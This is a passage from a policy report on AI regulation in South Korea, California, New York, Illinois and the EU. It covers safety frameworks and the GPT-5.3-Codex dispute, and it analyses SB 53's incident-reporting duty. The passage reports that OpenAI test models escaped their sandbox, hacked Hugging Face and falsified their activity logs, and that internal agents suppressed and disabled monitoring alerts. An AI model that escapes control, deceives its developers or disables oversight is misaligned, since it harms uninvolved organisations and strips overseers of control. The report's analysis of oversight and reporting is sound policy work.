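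The Act sets no test for whether supervision works. Like the EU's AI Act, it also sets no limit on how many cases one person may supervise.

The enforcement decree, which fills in the details, made some duties easier to check. A business must publish the main points of its plans on its website, along with the name and contact details of whoever supervises the system, and keep its records for five years. An official can check all of this in minutes. The decree did not specify how many errors the supervisor should catch or what a good explanation contains.

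The science ministry's guidelines help businesses decide whether their systems are high-impact, and a business can also ask the ministry for a ruling. But a system may fall outside the category if a person makes the final decision. The word "solely" in the GDPR creates the same problem. When the Act took effect, the ministry named highly automated self-driving vehicles as the only current example of high-impact AI. If the ministry continues to read the category this narrowly, the duties will rarely apply to the hiring and lending systems that the Act lists.

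Civil-society groups also found that the Act puts its duties on businesses that develop AI or offer AI products and services, and treats a hospital or bank that only uses such a product as a user to be protected. The patient or borrower has the most to lose but gets much less protection.

### Fines and preparation

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a business for neglecting human oversight only if the business ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year and to limit investigations to exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

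Even so, companies were poorly prepared. Startup Alliance, which supports new Korean companies, surveyed 101 AI start-ups shortly before the Act took effect and found that only about 2 per cent had a proper plan for complying. Many did not know what the law required. A grace period gives them time to find out, but without investigations or fines there are few decisions to show them what "supervise" means.

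The Act sets separate safety duties for models that were trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and meet further conditions on how advanced and risky they are. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. The Act defines these duties less precisely than the computing threshold. Officials said at the start that no model in the world yet met all the conditions.

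### What each country gains and gives up

| Question | China: filing before launch | South Korea: high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The company offering the service | A business that develops AI or offers products or services using it |
| On what trigger? | Launching a public service that could influence opinion | Providing a system that counts as high-impact, which the business first judges for itself |
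| What must it do or achieve? | At least 90 per cent acceptable answers, and the two refusal rates | Manage risks, arrange human supervision and explain results where technically feasible |
| What evidence remains? | The assessment report, test questions and keyword list | Published plans, and records for five years |
| Who checks it, and with what access? | CAC offices, using test accounts before launch | The science ministry, which can investigate suspected breaches |
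| What follows from failure? | No filing number, so no lawful public launch | An order to correct the problem, then a fine of up to 30 million won |

China gains a requirement that companies can't ignore, and the effort of writing exact thresholds is spread over more than a thousand filed services. In exchange, it gives up a good deal of accuracy on political subjects, and companies have a reason to put the tested questions ahead of harms that nobody counts. The power to block a launch is equally effective for safety and censorship, and a company that fails without being told why can't easily object.

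South Korea's law costs companies less and leaves them free to find better methods of oversight. It also sets no pass mark that officials could use to control what a chatbot says about politics. But it gives a rejected borrower little to rely on, because the lender can argue that its system isn't high-impact, that a full explanation isn't feasible, or that the supervisor named on its website is enough.

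## California's SB 53 and the safety frameworks developers write for themselves

California largely lets AI companies set their own pass marks and do their own testing, whereas Chinese regulators set a pass mark and test each chatbot themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of the most capable AI models to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and limit the severe risks of those models. They must follow it or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

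### Ten topics and no minimum content

Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. South Korea uses the same figure, but California adds no test of how advanced the model is. The framework duty applies only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

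The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

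| The framework must describe how the developer approaches | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| Using recognised standards and industry best practice | Which standards to use |
| Setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities | What to test, and which result crosses the threshold |
| Reducing the risks it finds | Which safeguards to apply |
| Reviewing risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively itself | Who reviews them, and who can stop the release |
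| Using outside assessors | Whom to invite, how often and with what access |
| Updating the framework | What prompts an update |
| Securing unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model works | How strong the security must be |
| Handling critical safety incidents | How to look for them |
| Governing itself so that these steps happen | Who is responsible |
| Managing risks from its own use of its models | How closely to monitor that use |

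The law specifies what is in the left column and lets the company decide what is in the right. For example, a developer could set its capability threshold at a score on a named test or at whatever its experts consider dangerous. The Act doesn't give any agency the power to set minimum content for the frameworks.

Other duties are more exact. With each new model, a large developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and security details from its documents but must keep the full versions for five years.

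The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. That exception doesn't cover the duty to follow the framework, so a company that honestly misread its own document could still be in breach.

| Question | SB 53's framework duty |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | A large frontier developer |
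| On what trigger? | Passing the computing and revenue thresholds |
| What must it do or achieve? | Publish a framework on ten topics and follow it |
| What evidence remains? | The framework, a report on each new model, and full copies of anything it redacted |
| Who checks it, and with what access? | The attorney general, without a programme of routine inspections; anyone can read the published documents |
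| What follows from failure? | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek |

A company with just over $500 million in revenue would face a penalty of at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue for one violation. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause names only large ones.

### New York and Illinois

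New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model. The New York details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the account of Illinois's audit duty comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force from | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; up to $1 million per violation |
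| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 |

### Why California lets companies choose

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, explains the reasoning. Legislators risk locking in rules that don't work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own methods and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules later. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another now works at the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports.

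This is a reasonable answer to Kaplow's problem of writing precise rules before anyone knows the right conduct. But it depends on companies disclosing specifics, such as which test they ran, what the score was and what they did next. A legislature learns almost nothing from a promise to apply appropriate safeguards.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and relies instead on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has enacted the kind of broad duties that *From Principles to Rules* recommended, but has so far provided little of the close oversight meant to go with them.

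### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, meaning that it might remove existing obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

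The argument is about the row for High cybersecurity capability in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). If OpenAI uses a model with that capability on a large scale internally, the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These should stop a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The risks column describes the danger that such a model could bypass OpenAI's technical controls. That description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

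The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, to mean that High cybersecurity capability alone triggered the requirement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, called the wording "ambiguous" and said that OpenAI had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

| A model with High cybersecurity capability and | Watchdog's reading | OpenAI's reading |
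|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| No long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
| Unknown long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Unclear |

The watchdog has the better argument on the wording. A separate row of the framework already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked area, so the cybersecurity row would add little on OpenAI's reading. But OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to succeed at sabotage. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, saw no ambiguity in the table, while *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary, listed the misalignment safeguards as a requirement but added "probably".

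Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, GPT-5.3-Codex belongs in the last row of the table above. The company said it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The system card reports that American government testers saw the model still making new findings after tens of hours of analysis. This makes it harder to confidently deny that the model could run an attack without direction, though it doesn't prove that it could.

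OpenAI also handled uncertainty about two capabilities differently. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but for autonomy, which it could not measure well either, it proceeded as if the capability were absent. The choice mattered because OpenAI concedes in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a report on autonomy safeguards.

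OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and by early December 2026 it did not appear to have brought a separate case over the release. It pursued OpenAI over a later cyberattack, in July, by experimental OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After that attack, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

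California subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued the company on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The caption of the state's complaint cites its unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53 (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

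No court appears to have ruled on what the disputed row requires. OpenAI has said it will clarify its intended meaning in future versions, so the company accused of breaking the rule may also decide what it means.

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to do

The dispute was possible only because OpenAI had written a fairly specific requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

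| Area | Median score | Score from combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Governing risk, such as who decides and who audits | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |

Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Measures against losing control of a model were poorly developed, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. For major steps such as pausing development, most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", so it would be hard to show that a company had broken its commitment.

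These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The researchers also had to use judgement, and three of them worked on the earlier proposal that their benchmark builds on. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, so a low score for AI developers isn't surprising. But a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, which weakens the excuse that nobody yet knows how to write a better framework.

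### Changes that companies do not announce

A reader who relies on a framework also needs to know when a promise in it changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (September 2026) measured how much companies disclose about their revisions. He collected the public versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven companies with more than one. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a threshold, who had to act or how strongly the text bound the company. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

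Companies had published such an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told a reader | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment or its general subject, and the direction of the change | 140 | 36 per cent |
| The commitment or its general subject, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34 per cent |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30 per cent |

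Google DeepMind defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerated research and development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version replaced the number and dates with a reference to "historical rates". The company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

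Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies also added 173 commitments, and if these are counted as changes, the 230 make up just under half of the total. Accounts of the changes left out the direction or substance of 70 per cent of those that weakened or removed a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

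Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass and did the checks, although Anthropic's own framework was among those studied. The models often disagreed with his final coding on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, and agreement was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. But their overall rates were close to his, so the main pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. The study can't show whether a company meant to hide anything.

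SB 53's 30-day rule partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to justify material changes to their frameworks. But a company can explain why it revised its safeguards without listing the ones it dropped. Accounts published after the law took effect were no more complete than earlier ones, though eight pairs are too few to judge the law's effect.

### The advantage of promising less

Suppose company A promises not to release a model that solves more than 20 of 100 hacking tasks until an outside evaluator has tested its safeguards. Company B promises only to "apply appropriate safeguards". Each then skips outside testing and releases a model that solves 30 of the tasks. Company A has broken its framework and could owe the state up to $1 million. Company B probably hasn't broken its own, even though it took the same risk and told the public less about it. Company A's lawyers have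 good reason to suggest company B's wording for the next edition, and SB 53 allows the change if the company publishes it with a justification.

SB 53 makes the company's own safety framework the legal standard from the first day, without the years of court rulings that Edelman describes. This helps when the framework is specific, because the state can enforce a promise that used to be voluntary. But the prospect of enforcement also gives the company a reason to be less specific.

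OpenAI now has two documents that differ in this way. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the framework that SB 53 requires. It describes its second tier of cybersecurity capability in nearly the same words as the High level in the *Preparedness Framework*, but it attaches no specific misalignment safeguard to that tier. OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" there. If only this document binds OpenAI under SB 53, breaking the more detailed *Preparedness Framework* might not violate the framework duty.

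The *Frontier Governance Framework* is undated, so it isn't clear whether it applied when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says it has two documents because this one, which is more general, is meant to meet legal requirements in both California and the EU, while the *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, which may go further than the law. Even so, having two documents lets a company keep its most exact promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

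Commercial pressure also works against these frameworks. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such frameworks once they became inconvenient. Training the best models costs billions of dollars, and Hermle and Leicht argue that the investors who fund it won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

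Publication, however, gives companies a reason to make their frameworks specific. The Midas Project could make its accusation within days because the framework and the system card were public, and OpenAI had to defend its reading in the press. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public comparison when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. A company with a vague framework may score badly next to a competitor that has committed to a specific test. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once fought, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, though the request came after the attack on Hugging Face.

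These pressures have not yet produced detailed frameworks across the industry. Reputation matters most to a company whose staff and customers care about safety, and xAI's silence about its revisions suggests that some companies can ignore reputational pressure. Much of the evidence dates from before SB 53 took effect, so the law may still improve the frameworks.

Whistleblowers are a stronger check because a vaguely worded framework gives a developer less protection against them. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. It also protects them if they report activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, whatever the company's framework says. Large developers must also give these employees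 an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about a report. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of the whistleblower reports his office has reviewed, which should give the first public indication of how often employees report to his office.

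## The July 2026 OpenAI breach and the definition of a reportable incident

SB 53 also requires frontier developers to report certain dangerous events to the state, whatever they promise in their own frameworks. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally gained internet access the company had not meant to give them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No person directed the attack. California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

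### The reporting duty

The duty's wording, which Counsel Stack reproduces, is fairly exact about everything except the event that sets it off.

| Question | SB 53's incident reports |
|---|---|
| Who must act? | A frontier developer |
| On what trigger? | Discovering a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models |
| What must it do or achieve? | Report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
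| What evidence remains? | A report giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model |
| Who checks it, and with what access? | Cal OES, which reviews the reports that developers send; members of the public can also file one |
| What follows from failure? | For large developers, a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |

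The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. As described in the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the first three require harm.

| Category | Harm required | The July breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or takes them | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm from an event on the Act's catastrophic scale: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Far below that scale |
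| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must meet two further conditions | Disputed |

A model could therefore escape its developer's control and destroy $900 million of property, and the incident would fall outside the first three categories if nobody was hurt.

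### The fourth category, element by element

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether the breach fits the fourth category. That category applies only if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, did so outside any test "designed to elicit this behavior", and did so in a way that shows the risk of a catastrophe has materially grown.

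The models got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. This looks deceptive, but they may have been using every available means to solve the task, without trying to mislead anyone. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public accounts did not show whether the models had hidden what they were doing. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since reported that an outside investigation found the models had falsified parts of their activity logs, which suggests that they had. That makes the first element much easier to establish, although a company could still dispute whether software can intend to deceive.

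The second element depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could carry out hacking tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, it had not designed the test to see whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company, so this element is arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says instead that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's wording, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to produce the deception itself. Under the broader reading, a developer could avoid telling the state about almost anything that happened during a test.

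Arnold and Llerena consider the third element the hardest to satisfy. The breach caused limited financial loss and no physical injury, far less than the Act's definition of a catastrophe requires. Better hacking skills do make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI. But the Act's list of catastrophic conduct includes a model evading its developer's control and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The July breach involved both on a smaller scale, so it could count as evidence that a larger breach had become more likely. The Act also doesn't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk, which could be the risk from the developer's previous model or the risk the developer had estimated before the test.

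The definition requires all three elements, so doubts about each one compound. Suppose a company's lawyer sees a 70 per cent chance that a court would find deception, an 80 per cent chance that it would place the event outside the excluded tests, and a 40 per cent chance that it would find increased catastrophic risk. If the three are independent, the chance that the company had to report is about 22 per cent.

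New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena. New York's shorter deadline will therefore apply to the same narrow set of events.

### The hearing of 10 August

Two committees of the California State Assembly held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). By then, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had also entered other organisations' systems. Snow acknowledged that the state knew about these incidents because the companies had chosen to publish them, not because any law required it.

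He did not tell the committees which condition the breach had failed to meet. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, replied by listing the law's thresholds for computing power, spending, injuries and damage, but did not mention deception. The committees' background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California State Assembly, 2026), likewise described the duty as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The discussion thus largely passed over deception, the only category under which OpenAI might have had to report. OpenAI's witness said he could not give the breach a legal classification until the company had finished its investigation.

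Bauer-Kahan said the law seemed to leave "gaping holes" in the information the state needs to manage a serious cyberattack. She said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. When she asked whether the state's reporting portal had received any reports, Snow replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and gave no number. He said Cal OES was reviewing the thresholds and would work with legislators if changes were needed.

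A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary crimes, such as the theft of an AI company's customer records, but it is a weak defense in this case because the company's own models carried out the attack. Snow himself had told legislators that the summer's incidents were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models breaking into uninvolved businesses on their own.

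Anthropic's witness also suggested reconsidering how much computing power brings a model under the law, because one of the models in her company's incidents was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the breach. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing before July. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, so Wiener's claim cannot be tested.

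### How the public learned of the breach

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control of the models only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's, well within the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed. It was public, whereas reports to Cal OES are exempt from California's public-records law. Cal OES may share those reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also produce an anonymised, aggregate summary each year. If the breach had been reportable and OpenAI had sent only the required report, the public might have learned very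 little from it.

Publication also led to further discoveries. Anthropic's witness told the hearing that, after OpenAI's announcement, the company searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. A confidential report to one state office would not have prompted that search unless the office had passed on a warning.

But voluntary disclosure has limits. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to another incident, in May, which the company had not disclosed. OpenAI also set the terms on which outsiders could investigate the July breach. It gave access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, published in late August, covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular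 activity in May.

The outside investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They also did not examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew at the time. OpenAI's witness had told legislators that the company did not want to mark its own homework, and the investigators produced evidence about the models' behaviour that nobody else had published. But the agreement largely excluded OpenAI's own conduct, which a regulator would want to assess.

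### A report that depends on its own findings

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law is circular. A developer must report an incident only if it involved deception and showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but often nobody can establish either without the kind of information a report is meant to provide. A comparable law would require a chemical plant to report a leak only after showing that the leak had made a mass poisoning more likely.

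The deadline has the same weakness. The 15 days start when the developer discovers "the critical safety incident", so a company that knows its model broke into another firm can argue that it has not yet discovered an incident as the law defines it. The outside investigators' report, with its evidence of falsified logs, appeared about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement. A developer that investigates less thoroughly will find less evidence of deception and so have fewer incidents to report.

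Even a developer that reports an incident need not disclose much. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the July breach that the four required items would leave unanswered, including how long OpenAI took to detect it, whether earlier incidents should have alerted the company, how hard the test environment was to escape, and what safeguards would be in place when testing resumed. The law allows, but does not require, the developer to amend its report when it learns more.

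SB 53 has a second reporting channel that might help. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that these are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are due whether or not anyone has been hurt. But Arnold and Llerena warn that if a law requires companies to report on their assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to do fewer or less rigorous assessments.

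### A wide trigger and a short first notice

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports on events that would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. These could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Companies would have to report any loss of control or deception, but an event could require a report without involving either. The theft of a model would count even if no one was injured. The duty would also cover models that a company uses only internally, since these are often more capable than its public models and may run with fewer safeguards.

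A wide trigger is easier to justify when the first report is short. If a full report would distract a company from containing an incident, the law could require only a simple notice at first, with details to follow once the company had resolved the incident or when officials asked for them. Legislators could keep narrow definitions for the more burdensome disclosures. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency adjust the categories by regulation, because events that are surprising now may become routine. They would give officials the power to investigate when a company's answers are incomplete.

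The most obvious problem is the number of reports. According to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each reported 80 events a year, and an official needed one hour to read a short notice and 40 hours to examine a full report, short notices for all 400 events would take 400 hours to read and full reports would take 16,000 hours to examine.

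| System | Work for officials each year |
|---|---|
| A full report on all 400 events | 16,000 hours, or about nine full-time officials |
| 400 short notices, with full reports on the 40 most worrying | 2,000 hours, or slightly more than one official |

The figures are invented, but they show why the second stage matters. The saving depends on officials recognising the 40 worrying events from a few lines of text, so the agency would need staff who understand the technology. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that companies could send notices of less urgent events in regular batches.

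Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Companies will write more frankly if competitors and journalists can't read their reports, and publishing the details of a security failure might help somebody repeat it. But secrecy also keeps the information from other developers with the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena want clear rules that protect trade secrets while letting states share reports with federal agencies and close allies, and they criticise state laws that restrict sharing companies' internal-use assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company isn't punished for finding its own problems. That would go too far for a serious incident, because officials need to know which company to ask for details.

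### OpenAI's proposal

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or under evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information, The Next Web reports. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

That trigger is much easier to apply than the fourth category because it does not depend on a model's intentions or on the chance of a catastrophe. It would clearly cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But it focuses on harm to outsiders, and some warning signs appear before any outsider is involved. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking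 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If an agent did this without touching another company's systems, the incident could fall outside OpenAI's definition, though it would be close to what the existing fourth category was written to catch.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that continuous monitoring would cost smaller developers proportionally more and could protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepted that the safeguards might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Legislators could reduce this problem by limiting the monitoring duty to large developers, as SB 53 already does for safety frameworks.

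The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and California does not appear to have changed the definition of a critical safety incident by early December 2026. On 31 August the legislature approved a separate bill, SB 813, to set up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks (MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026)).

### The attorney general's case

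The state had no incident report, so it used its general powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the breach before serving his subpoena at the end of September. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that other states were also asking questions.

In his lawsuit of 16 November, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored warning signs in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about its precautions. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards since the breach and published detailed technical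 and independent reports.

The complaint also shows how hard it can be to get information after an incident. The California Attorney General's Office had the power to demand documents, but it alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the state still lacked a full list four months after the breach. If OpenAI had been required to send a short notice of each loss of control, the state would have received that list as the incidents happened.

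The complaint cites OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control as evidence against the company. This is normal, but it gives other developers' lawyers a reason to resist a wider reporting duty unless the law limits how the state may use the reports. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and even a decision under the nuisance and unfair-competition laws might not settle what counts as a critical safety incident.

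## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

California received no incident report about the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendment postponed the duties on hiring and lending software but not these rules. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules.

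### From Article 55 to a company's own framework

Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model for the AI Office and for companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

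Developers of these models must evaluate them, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples of these risks, including chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

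Article 55 doesn't specify how to measure systemic risks or how much risk is acceptable. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that fill in these details. Nine independent experts led the work on the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It came out in July 2025 with chapters on transparency and copyright.

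| Stage | Who writes it | What it adds on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | EU legislators | A duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Commitment 4 of the code | The independent experts | A promise to decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead |
| Measure 4.1 of the code | The independent experts | Measurable risk tiers and a reasoned case for them |
| Safety framework | The developer | The tiers themselves |
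| Model report | The developer | One model's results and the reasons for releasing it |

The developer sends its framework and model reports to the AI Office, which can question them.

### What the measure on risk tiers fixes

A risk tier is a level of capability at which a model becomes more dangerous, such as being able to plan and carry out a cyberattack alone. Measure 4.1 requires "appropriate" tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

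| What the code fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities | Which capability to test, with which test, and what score counts |
| At least one tier must lie beyond what the model can do | How far beyond |
| The developer must add a safety margin for uncertainty | How large the margin is |
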